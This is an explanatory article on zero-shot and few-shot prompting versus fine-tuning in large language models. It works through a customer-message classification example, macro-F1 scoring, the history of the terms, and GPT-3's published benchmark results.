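# Zero-shot and few-shot learning in large language models

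## How a language model is given a task

A large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It can translate a letter, answer a question or sort a complaint, and there are two ways to give it a particular task. An engineer can train it further on examples of the task, which changes the numbers inside the model. Or a user can describe the task in the prompt, the text the model receives, without changing those numbers. Prompting is called zero-shot when the prompt contains only an instruction, and few-shot when it also contains a few worked examples. Before 2020, further training was the normal method, and it took more work than prompting.

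### Tokens, prediction and weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the string "tiktoken is great!" splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Common words tend to be single tokens, while unusual words tend to be split into several. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. The count varies with the model and the language, and it affects the price because providers charge by the token.

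Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the text "So long and thanks for", after which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the model picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it has written, for example, a whole essay.

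The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. There are a great many of them. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets them from general text before anyone has a particular task in mind. At each position in the text the model predicts the next token, and the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the next word was "all", a probability of 0.44 costs 0.82. Had the word been "that", at 0.08, the cost would have been 2.53. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the goal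 as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{i} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \ldots, x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, the outer sum runs over the texts and the inner one over the positions in each text. Nobody has to label anything for this, since the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. That is why pretraining can use billions of words, and why the trouble starts only when someone wants a specific task done.

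### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

A firm might want to sort each customer message into one of four classes: billing, fault, cancellation or other. If it has a pretrained model, which continues text, it needs a way to make that model sort messages.

One answer is to pose the sorting as a continuation. Jurafsky and Martin show the trick with the unfinished sentence "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". If the model gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative" as the next token, the sentence counts as positive. The firm can do the same with a text such as this:

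> Sort the customer message into one of these classes: billing, fault, cancellation, other. Message: You charged my card twice in March. Class:

The prompt is all the text that the model gets before it answers. If the prompt asks the model to classify a customer message about billing, the most likely next token should be "billing". The prompt has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account, so the window limits how much a user can explain. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A customer message of 250 characters takes about 60 tokens, so about thirty messages with their correct classes would have filled it. Context windows have since grown to tens of thousands of tokens and well beyond.

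A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it changes the context and the activations, which are temporary values the network computes while producing its answer. These values last for only one request, so the user has to send the instruction again each time. But the user can change the task by editing a sentence.

A language model can also be given a task by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes its weights. To classify messages, for example, a firm would fine-tune the model on labelled examples, each pairing a message with its correct class. The firm can then send a message without any instruction and get a class back. To change the task, it must train the model again.

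### One model for each task

In the years before 2020, the standard tool for fine-tuning was BERT, a pretrained model from Google. BERT is not a large language model in the sense above, since it doesn't continue text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by hiding 15% of the tokens in each passage and having it fill the gaps from the words on both sides. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The smaller version has 110 million weights and the larger has 340 million. BERT outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token, plus one for a special marker at the start that serves as a summary of the whole input.

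To turn this into a message sorter, the engineer adds one part, an output layer on top of the summary vector with one row of weights for each class. In the smaller BERT the vector has 768 entries, so the firm's four classes need 4 × 768 = 3,072 new weights, added to the 110 million the model already has. The layer turns the summary vector into four probabilities that add up to one. The model is then trained on the labelled messages with the same kind of loss as before, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. This training adjusts both the old and the new weights. In their sentence-classification experiments, Devlin and colleagues went over each dataset three times. Each of their results took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

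Fine-tuning took little computing, but collecting the labeled examples took a lot of work. The eight sentence tasks on which Devlin and colleagues reported results had between 2,500 and 392,000 training examples each. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put the usual requirement at "thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples" and stressed that new examples have to be collected for every new task. It also warned that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, score well on test questions from the same source, and do worse on the real task. It acknowledged that fine-tuning gave strong results on many benchmarks, generally better than prompting did at the time.

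Customer messages were a common case. *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes a system that Uber built for its support staff, who had been sorting each ticket by hand into one of thousands of types. The company trained its models on 2.8 million past tickets, and its best network picked the right type for about 66% of tickets. This was accurate enough to be useful because the software offered staff its top three guesses and let them choose. In a randomised trial, the time to handle a ticket fell by about 10%. Unlike many firms, though, Uber had an archive of tickets that its own staff had already sorted.

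Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset can still work well. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) published 13,083 customer-service queries to a bank, sorted into 77 classes, and fine-tuned the larger BERT on different amounts of them. With 10 examples for each class, 770 in all, it classified 83.4% of test queries correctly. With 30 for each class it reached 90.0%, and with the full training set 93.7%. Good performance on this task therefore took thousands of examples, though a firm with four broad classes instead of 77 fine ones could probably manage with fewer.

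Fine-tuning also produced a separate model for each task. Devlin and colleagues started every task from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuned a separate copy for each, so eight tasks on the larger BERT mean eight copies and 2.7 billion weights to store and run. An engineer can reduce this burden by freezing the pretrained network, sharing it among all the tasks, and training only a small classifier for each. BERT did much worse when frozen. Casanueva and colleagues got 67.6% from it with 10 examples for each class and 87.2% with the full data. But when they froze and combined two other networks, which had been pretrained on conversations, they got 85.2% and 93.4%, matching or beating fine-tuned BERT. With either network alone, training at the smallest data size took about a minute on an ordinary processor. The extra model for each task can thus be very small, but its classifier still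 needs some labeled examples to learn the classes.

### What the firm does before it sorts a message

Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, studied how teams at Microsoft build such systems, through 14 interviews and a survey that 551 employees answered. They describe the work in nine stages, from settling the requirements to monitoring the finished model. For the firm with its four classes, the stages come to roughly this:

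1. Decide on the classes, and write rules for the borderline cases. Does "I'm leaving because you charged me twice" count as billing or cancellation?
2. Collect past messages from wherever they sit, such as email, web forms and chat logs.
3. Clean them, which means taking out duplicates, empty messages and garbled records.
4. Label them. Engineers, people who know the business or paid crowd workers read each message and assign a class.
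5. Set some of the labelled messages aside as a test set and keep them out of training.
6. Fine-tune, usually several times over. Devlin and colleagues tried four settings of the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and kept the best one for each task.
7. Score the result on the test set and, if it disappoints, go back to any earlier stage.
8. Put the model on a server and connect it to the inbox.

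Labelling requires reading more messages than the firm needs for training, because some kinds of message are rarer than others. If 2% of messages are cancellations and the firm wants 100 cancellations to train on, someone has to read about 5,000 messages, unless the firm has a quicker way to find them.

After launch, the firm has to keep monitoring incoming messages, since a new product or a price rise changes what customers write about, and the old labelled messages stop resembling the new ones. Amershi and colleagues describe teams that go back to collect more representative data and run the workflow again. If the firm adds a fifth class, such as refunds, it has to relabel some of the messages under "billing" and add a row to the output layer for the new class. Picking out angry messages would be a new task, which needs new labels, even on the same messages, and new training.

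### Accuracy and macro-F1

However it gives the model its task, the firm needs a score to tell whether the sorting works. The obvious choice is accuracy, the share of messages the model puts in the right class. Accuracy is less informative when one class is rare, and the firm may well care most about its rare class, cancellation.

Macro-F1 is the usual remedy. It builds on two quantities for each class, for which Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives the standard definitions. Precision is the share of the messages that the model put in the class that do belong there. Recall is the share of the messages belonging to the class that the model found. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low if either one is low. In counts it is simpler:

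$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{assigned} + \text{actual}}$$

Here "assigned" is the number of messages the model put in the class, and "actual" is the number that belong there. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of all classes' F1 scores, so a class with one message counts as much as a class with a thousand.

Suppose there are ten test messages: four about billing, three about faults, one cancellation and two others. Models A and B each get nine right. Model A files the cancellation under billing, and Model B files a billing message under other.

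| Class | Actual | A: assigned | A: correct | A: F1 | B: assigned | B: correct | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.89 | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Fault | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Cancellation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |

Both models have an accuracy of 0.90, but macro-F1 is 0.72 for A and 0.91 for B. Model A never finds a cancellation, and the firm could not have seen this from accuracy alone. Molino and colleagues found the same pattern at Uber. They plotted the F1 of each ticket type against its frequency and found that their network did much better on the common types, which had more training data.

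Opitz points out that macro-F1 doesn't treat classes strictly equally, because the F1 of one class depends on how common the others are. If billing messages doubled and the model kept mistaking the same small share of them for cancellations, the precision of the cancellation class would fall, and macro-F1 with it, even though the model was no worse. Another formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions, though for Model A they agree to two decimal places. Published macro-F1 scores are hard to compare unless the papers state which formula they used.

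A test set of ten messages is also far too small. If it contains only one cancellation, the model's decision on that message determines the score for the whole class and changes macro-F1 by more than a quarter. To measure the rare class properly, the firm needs dozens of labelled cancellations in its test set, even if it uses a prompt.

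## What zero-shot and few-shot mean

The terms zero-shot and few-shot are older than large language models. Researchers first used them for classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several classes. The number was how many labelled examples of a class the model could learn from. OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) applied the terms to prompts, which changed their meaning. Both senses are still in use, so the same term can describe two quite different experiments.

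### Naming a class without examples of it

An ordinary classifier can only give answers that occur in its training data. If a firm fine-tunes BERT to sort messages into billing, fault, cancellation and other, the model can never answer "refund", because its output layer has no row for that label. Zero-shot learning, in the older sense, gets around this limit by using a description of the new class. For example, suppose a model has learned to recognise horses from labelled photographs, none of which shows a zebra. If it also has the information that a zebra looks like a striped horse, it can correctly label a photograph of one.

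Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, did this for text and called it dataless classification. Their system turned any piece of text into a long list of numbers, one for each Wikipedia article, showing how closely the text's words matched that article. It did the same with each class name, then assigned a document to the class whose list was nearest to its own. They tested it on ten pairs of internet discussion groups, such as motorcycles and Microsoft Windows, where it had to pick the right group for each post. Using only the group names, it got 85.3% right, compared with 71.7% for a simple classifier trained on ten labelled posts and 92.4% for one trained on a hundred. The three ranked in the same order on questions from Yahoo! Answers. The method depends on class names that carry meaning. Chang and colleagues first had to rewrite "sci.med" as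 "science medicine", and a class called "other" would have given the system almost no information about which documents belonged there.

Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, tested a related idea on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery. They ended by imagining an agent that would receive a specification of a task, with very few examples or none, before attempting it, much as a language model now receives a prompt.

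The name zero-shot learning dates from 2009, when *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, formally defined the problem of predicting classes that were left out of a classifier's training set. The paper describes each class by its answers to a fixed list of questions. In its animal example, the five yes-or-no questions are whether the animal has fur, has a tail, breathes under water, eats meat and moves slowly, so a dog is yes, yes, no, yes, no. The model learns to predict these answers from an input, and a second step picks the class whose answers match best, even if the training set had no inputs from that class.

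Their experiment used brain scans of nine people thinking about 60 words, and crowd workers' answers to 218 questions about each word. They trained the model on 58 words, then had it match scans for the other two to the correct word of the pair. It was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 69.7% when they replaced the crowd workers' answers with statistics on which words occur together in web text. The model had no labelled scans of the two test words in either case, so the difference came from the word descriptions.

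### A few examples of each new class

In few-shot learning, the model gets a small number of labelled examples of the new class. In *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2006), Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona showed that a program could learn useful information about a category of objects from one image or a handful, when the usual methods took thousands. Their program first learned a few categories from many images and used them to form general knowledge of what a model of a category tends to look like. It then adjusted this knowledge using the new images. They tested the program on 101 categories.

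*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2016) used the N-way k-shot task, a format that many later papers share. The model gets k labelled examples from each of N classes that it has not trained on, and must sort further inputs into those classes. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/N. In one test, a network trained on 1,200 handwritten characters from many alphabets was given one drawing each of five unfamiliar characters. It sorted new drawings of the five with 98.1% accuracy, and with twenty unfamiliar characters its accuracy was 93.8%.

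The network compares the new drawing with each labelled drawing and turns the similarities into shares that add up to one. If the five shares are 0.80, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, the new drawing gets the label of the drawing with 0.80. The network's weights don't change, and the labelled drawings are part of its input, much as demonstrations are part of a prompt. But Vinyals and colleagues also tried fine-tuning their networks on those few labelled drawings, and they still called that version one-shot because it used one example per class. In the older sense, then, the number of shots is the number of examples per class, whether or not the weights change.

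### How the words moved to prompts

GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, predicts text rather than choosing from a list of classes. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that ordinary web pages already contain tasks along with their solutions. For example, they found sentences in their training text that quote French and then translate it into English. A model that learns to predict such sentences well has to learn some translation, even though nobody labelled them as translation exercises.

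GPT-2 can be prompted to do a task with text that the answer would naturally continue. For summaries, the prompt was a news article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people online often write before a summary. On a scale that measures overlap with reference summaries, GPT-2 averaged 21.4 points with this hint and 15.0 without it. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The hint steered the model towards summarising, but the summaries were poor.

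Radford and colleagues called all their GPT-2 tests zero-shot, meaning that they had not changed the model's weights or structure for the task. This was confusing because some of their prompts contained solved examples, which researchers would now call few-shot prompting. The translation prompt contained example pairs, each an English sentence, an equals sign and its French version, before the sentence to translate. The prompt for factual questions contained example questions with their answers.

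Brown and colleagues took up the problem in a footnote to the GPT-3 paper. "Zero-shot transfer", they wrote, fits in the sense that nobody updates the weights, but the method often supplies demonstrations when the model is used, so it doesn't really learn from zero examples. They decided to name the settings by the number of demonstrations in the input, and set out four of them:

- **Fine-tuning** changes the weights by training on a labelled dataset for the task.
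- **Few-shot** gives the model several demonstrations, typically 10 to 100, which was as many as would fit in GPT-3's context window.
- **One-shot** gives it a description of the task and a single demonstration. Brown and colleagues kept this apart because people often receive tasks this way. A crowd worker, for instance, commonly gets instructions and one worked example.
- **Zero-shot** gives it only the description.

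"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) orders four settings by how much task-specific data each one needs: fine-tuning, few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot. It describes zero-shot as the most convenient setting but also the hardest, and sometimes unfairly hard, because an instruction alone can be ambiguous. Even a person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" might not know which columns to include.

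The number in "k-shot" also means something different in the GPT-3 paper. In an N-way k-shot task, k is the number of examples per class, so a 4-way 1-shot task has four examples. In the paper, K is the total number of demonstrations, so a prompt with those four examples is four-shot. A one-shot prompt for the firm's four classes includes an example of only one class.

The meaning of "prompt" has also changed. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting and its vocabulary, notes that Brown and colleagues used the word for the new input alone and called the instruction the "task description". Recent papers use "prompt" for all the text the model receives.

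### The notation

Vinyals and colleagues wrote the probability of a label as depending on the new input and the set of labelled examples. Radford and colleagues wrote the probability of an output as depending on the input and the "task", and put words like "TL;DR:" and example pairs alike under that heading. Giving the instruction and the demonstrations separate symbols removes the ambiguity:

$$y \sim p(y \mid I, D_k, x;\ \theta), \qquad D_k = \{(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)\}$$

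Here $y$ is the answer, $I$ the instruction, $D_k$ the $k$ demonstrations, $x$ the new input and $\theta$ the weights. The sign $\sim$ means the model draws the answer from the probability distribution on its right. Whoever writes the prompt chooses $I$, $D_k$ and $x$, while $\theta$ stays fixed. Zero-shot means $k = 0$, one-shot $k = 1$ and few-shot a small $k$.

A prompt can also omit the instruction. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", with no mention of translating into Spanish. This prompt is still one-shot, but the model has to infer the task from the single demonstration.

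The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose "cancellation" splits into two tokens. If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the first and then 0.95 to the second, the word's probability is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The firm can calculate this for all four class names and choose the one with the highest probability, or it can let the model write its answer and take the class from that.

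In the same notation, fine-tuning takes two steps. Training on $n$ labelled examples changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and the model then predicts the answer with $p(y \mid x;\ \theta')$. The examples no longer appear to the right of the bar because whatever the model learned from them is now in $\theta'$.

### One message, four ways to sort it

The firm's earlier prompt about a double charge is zero-shot, since it holds only an instruction and the message:

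```
Sort the customer message into one of these classes: billing, fault, cancellation, other.

Message: You charged my card twice in March.
Class:
```

The one-shot prompt puts one sorted message in between:

```
Sort the customer message into one of these classes: billing, fault, cancellation, other.

Message: The app closes every time I open my invoices.
Class: fault

Message: You charged my card twice in March.
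Class:
```

With four demonstrations, the firm can show every class once:

```
Sort the customer message into one of these classes: billing, fault, cancellation, other.

Message: The app closes every time I open my invoices.
Class: fault

Message: I'm leaving because you charged me twice.
Class: cancellation

Message: Why is my June bill higher than May's?
Class: billing

Message: Do you have a shop in Leeds?
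Class: other

Message: You charged my card twice in March.
Class:
```

Two of these demonstrations settle borderline cases that the instruction leaves open. A message from a customer who is leaving over a double charge counts as a cancellation, and a message about an app that fails on the invoices page counts as a fault, even though it mentions invoices. The firm could have kept the prompt zero-shot by stating both rules in the instruction instead.

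The three prompts are about 35, 50 and 100 tokens long, at four characters per token. Only the last message changes between requests. Schulhoff and colleagues call the fixed text with its empty slot a prompt template.

Fine-tuning would use the same sorted messages to adjust the model's weights, and the input would then be only the sentence "You charged my card twice in March." Four messages would be far too few in practice. The smallest run in Casanueva and colleagues' tests on bank queries used ten examples per class.

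### Three questions behind one word

People use "zero-shot" and "few-shot" to answer three different questions:

1. How many demonstrations does the prompt contain?
2. Do the weights change for the task?
3. Did the training data already contain the task?

Brown and colleagues used the terms to describe the demonstrations. Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" to describe the weights, and Palatucci and colleagues used it to describe the training data. These three properties can occur in almost any combination, so a single word causes confusion. The table lists them for some cases that are easy to mislabel.

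| Case | Demonstrations in the prompt | Weights change? | Task in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's zero-shot prompt | 0 | No | Probably, in some form |
| GPT-2's translation test | Some | No | Yes, in small amounts |
| BERT fine-tuned on 10 bank queries per class | 0 | Yes | Yes, as 770 labelled queries |
| A ten-page labelling guide without examples | 0 | No | Probably, in some form |
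| Examples hidden in a system prompt | As many as the operator put there | No | Probably, in some form |
| A benchmark that was in the training text | Any number | No | Yes, perhaps with the answers |

The old and new senses of "few-shot" conflict most often when a model is fine-tuned on a few examples. In Vinyals and colleagues' usage, the run with ten queries for each of 77 classes is a 77-way 10-shot task. In the GPT-3 paper's usage, it is fine-tuning, because the weights change and the prompt contains no demonstrations. "Few-shot fine-tuning" is a reasonable name for it, but shortening that to "few-shot" makes the result easy to mistake for evidence about prompting.

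The labelling guide raises the opposite problem, since it gives the model a lot of information and the prompt still counts as zero-shot. Ten pages of 500 words come to about 6,700 tokens, more than three times what GPT-3 could take in. Schulhoff and colleagues describe a real case on a much smaller scale. Their prompt engineer wanted a model to find signs of "entrapment", a clinical term for feeling trapped, in posts by people seeking support. The model could not define the term when asked, so the engineer had to put the definition in the prompt. The engineer labelled the version with background material and no examples "0-shot with context", which is more informative than "zero-shot" alone. Many real guides would not count as zero-shot anyway, because they contain examples. If page six says that "I'm leaving because you charged me twice" is a cancellation, that sentence is a demonstration,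 even in running prose, because it pairs an input with its correct output.

A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before whatever the user types. Suppose the firm puts its four sorted messages there, and an employee types in only a new customer message. The prompt is four-shot, even though the employee may think of it as zero-shot, because the model receives all of the text as one prompt. A researcher who tests a commercial chatbot through its website may therefore be unable to say what $k$ was, since the system prompt may not be visible.

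Benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions, sometimes end up in a model's training text. If the prompt contains no demonstrations and the weights stay fixed, the test is still "zero-shot" in the GPT-3 sense, but not in the older sense, because the model could have learned the answers in pretraining. Radford and colleagues checked for this by looking for runs of eight words that occurred both in the test sets and in GPT-2's training text. On average, 3.2% of the runs in common language-modelling test sets also appeared in the training text. In a set of questions about documents, about 15% of the news documents were in the training text, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points better on those, which raised its overall score by at most a point. The questions and answers themselves were not in the training text, because they were published after Radford and colleagues had finished collecting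 it. They concluded that overlap gave a small but consistent advantage. Brown and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-3 and left out or marked the few results that looked inflated.

A task can be in the training data even without matching text. Radford and colleagues deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training data, but a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. Some of it appeared alongside an English version, and GPT-2's translations depended on this kind of text. A current model trained on far more text has almost certainly processed examples of people sorting complaints, and instruction tuning, which trains a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, makes this even more likely. By Palatucci and colleagues' definition, few prompts to such a model are zero-shot. Outsiders usually can't check whether a task was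 in the training data, because companies seldom publish their training text. But anyone who has the whole prompt can count the demonstrations in it, which is a good practical reason to define "zero-shot" and "few-shot" by that number.

### Whether zero-shot prompting is in-context learning

Brown and colleagues gave the name "in-context learning" to doing a task from information in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Researchers disagree about whether an instruction alone qualifies. Schulhoff and colleagues trace the disagreement to the GPT-3 paper, which seems to define the term in two ways. In one passage, the model works from an instruction, a few demonstrations or both. Another passage lists "few-shot learning, or in-context learning" separately from one-shot and zero-shot learning, so the term seems to require demonstrations. A figure in the paper supports the broader definition,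 since it presents zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot as three settings for in-context learning.

Schulhoff and colleagues adopt the broad reading. They note that it differs from the formal definition in a 2023 survey by Dong and colleagues, which also starts from the GPT-3 paper. They add that practitioners often use the term only for cases where a model seems to learn a new task from its prompt.

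The broad reading of in-context learning, which counts instructions as well as examples, is better, provided that anyone reporting a result also states $k$. The firm can teach the model that a customer leaving over a double charge is a cancellation either by stating a rule or by including a sorted message. Both are tokens in the same prompt and both leave $\theta$ unchanged, so it would be strange to count only the sorted message. The narrow reading has two advantages. It keeps the term from covering nearly every use of a chatbot, and it avoids the oddity of calling something learning when the prompt contains no examples to learn from.

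Zero-shot and few-shot "learning" may not involve learning anything new. Brown and colleagues said they meant their terms to be neutral on whether a model learns a task from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. Schulhoff and colleagues go further and call the word "learning" misleading, because the prompt may only specify which of the model's existing skills to use.

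## What the GPT-3 experiments showed

GPT-2 could do some tasks from a prompt, but it did most of them badly. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it got 4% right. On CoQA, which asks a series of conversational questions about a passage, it trailed the best fine-tuned system by more than 35 points. Its small size was one plausible reason, since language models had steadily improved at predicting text as they grew. Brown and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, and tested whether it was also better at working from a prompt.

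### The design of the study

The GPT-3 experiments used eight models of the same design, the smallest with 125 million weights and the largest, GPT-3, with 175 billion. Each trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages, with some books and English Wikipedia. After training, the weights stayed fixed for every test.

Brown and colleagues then tested the models on more than two dozen public datasets and several tasks of their own. They ran nearly every test with no demonstrations, with one, and with a larger number, typically 10 to 100. The larger number was 5 for questions about long passages, 32 for each task in the SuperGLUE collection, 64 for trivia questions and 100 for word puzzles. They chose the demonstrations at random from each task's training set, usually drawing new ones for each test question. For questions with fixed options, they counted the option the model gave the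 highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. For other questions, the model generated its own answer.

When possible, the GPT-3 researchers tried several numbers of demonstrations on a separate set of labelled examples and used the best number for the final test. A 64-shot score therefore took more than 64 labels to produce, even though each prompt held only 64. The demonstrations also changed from question to question, so each score averages over many random sets. Someone who uses one fixed prompt could do better or worse than the published score.

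"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports no fine-tuning of GPT-3. All the fine-tuned systems in the comparisons are much smaller models, so the study can't show how much GPT-3 would have gained from fine-tuning.

### Scores on public benchmarks

TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, which GPT-3 had to answer from memory. It got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, got 50.1% after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents for the answer got 68.0%.

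The other two sets of factual questions were harder for GPT-3, and demonstrations helped more. On WebQuestions, its accuracy rose from 14.4% with no demonstrations to 41.5% with 64, and on Natural Questions it rose from 14.6% to 29.9%. The best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up scored 44.7% and 36.6%, respectively. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text.

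GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA in the zero-shot setting, 84.0 in the one-shot setting and 85.0 in the few-shot setting. These are F1 scores out of 100, which here measure word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. The best fine-tuned system scored 90.7, and people scored within three points of GPT-3's best result.

Translation was among the tasks that improved most with demonstrations. From Romanian into English, GPT-3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 19.9 with no demonstrations, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64. The best existing system scored 39.9 after training on data that included 608,000 labelled sentence pairs. One sentence pair cannot teach a model Romanian, so GPT-3 must have picked up the language in pretraining. Some of the improvement may also come from the wording of the prompt, because the zero-shot prompt was phrased as a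 question, while the other prompts put an equals sign between a sentence and its translation. From English into Romanian, GPT-3 reached only 21.0, against 38.5 for the best system.

SuperGLUE combines eight language tasks into one average. With 32 demonstrations in each prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. The larger BERT averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 labelled examples, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. The averages hide large differences between the tasks:

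| Task | What the model must do | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-3, 32 demonstrations | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 70.6 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a name missing from a news text | 71.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| WSC | Decide whom a pronoun refers to | 64.6 | 80.1 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | Mark the correct answers about a paragraph (F1) | 70.0 | 75.4 | 88.2 |
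| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 77.4 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a writer holds a clause to be true | 83.6 | 75.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 71.7 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 69.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 beat BERT on four of the eight tasks. When Brown and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, GPT-3 passed BERT's average with fewer than eight per task. This is strong evidence that a prompt can replace a great many labels. It is weaker evidence about prompting as a method, because GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights as BERT. The whole test also used more than 8 × 32 = 256 labels, because the 32 demonstrations changed with every question for six of the tasks, although no single prompt held more than 32.

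### Tasks invented for the study

A model trained on much of the web may have met any public benchmark, or something like it. Brown and colleagues therefore also invented tasks that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text. In five of them GPT-3 received a garbled word and had to restore the original. The test used 10,000 common words of 5 to 14 letters, and the longest prompts held 100 solved examples. The scores are the percentage of words that GPT-3 restored exactly:

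| Puzzle | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Move cycled letters back | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letter | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
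| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These puzzles are harder for a language model than they look. GPT-3's tokens averaged about 0.7 of a word, so the model did not receive most words letter by letter. To reconstruct "succession", it had to have learned from its training text how the tokens are spelled.

The arithmetic tests had 2,000 questions of each kind, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" With 50 solved problems in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% right on two-digit addition and 98.9% on two-digit subtraction. On three-digit numbers, it got 80.2% for addition and 94.2% for subtraction. It was right about a quarter of the time with four digits and 9 to 10% of the time with five. It got 29.2% on two-digit multiplication and 21.3% on problems with three single digits and two operations, such as 9 × (7 + 5).

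GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit addition problems right without any solved examples and 99.6% with one. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake that a model that had memorised a table of sums would be unlikely to make so often.

Two further tests used small samples. GPT-3 answered 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and scored 53.7% zero-shot, 59.1% one-shot and 65.2% few-shot. College applicants averaged 57%, and guessing gives 20%. The researchers also defined made-up words and asked for a sentence using each one. When the prompt defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." The researchers printed every sentence it produced in this test, but there were only a handful.

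Demonstrations also helped GPT-3 write longer text. Given only the first sentence of a supposed news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. Given three news articles followed by the title and subtitle of a new one, it reliably wrote short articles. About 80 people in the United States tried to tell these from articles by journalists and were right 52% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. The figure was 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model.

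### Where GPT-3 failed

GPT-3 failed most clearly on WiC, where it scored 49.4%, about what guessing would give on a task with two possible answers. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the prompt, and none did well.

On ANLI, the model must decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its designers collected the examples in three rounds, choosing ones that had fooled earlier models. Random guessing scores about 33%. With 50 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, compared with 73.8%, 50.7% and 48.3% for the best fine-tuned systems. All seven smaller models did no better than chance.

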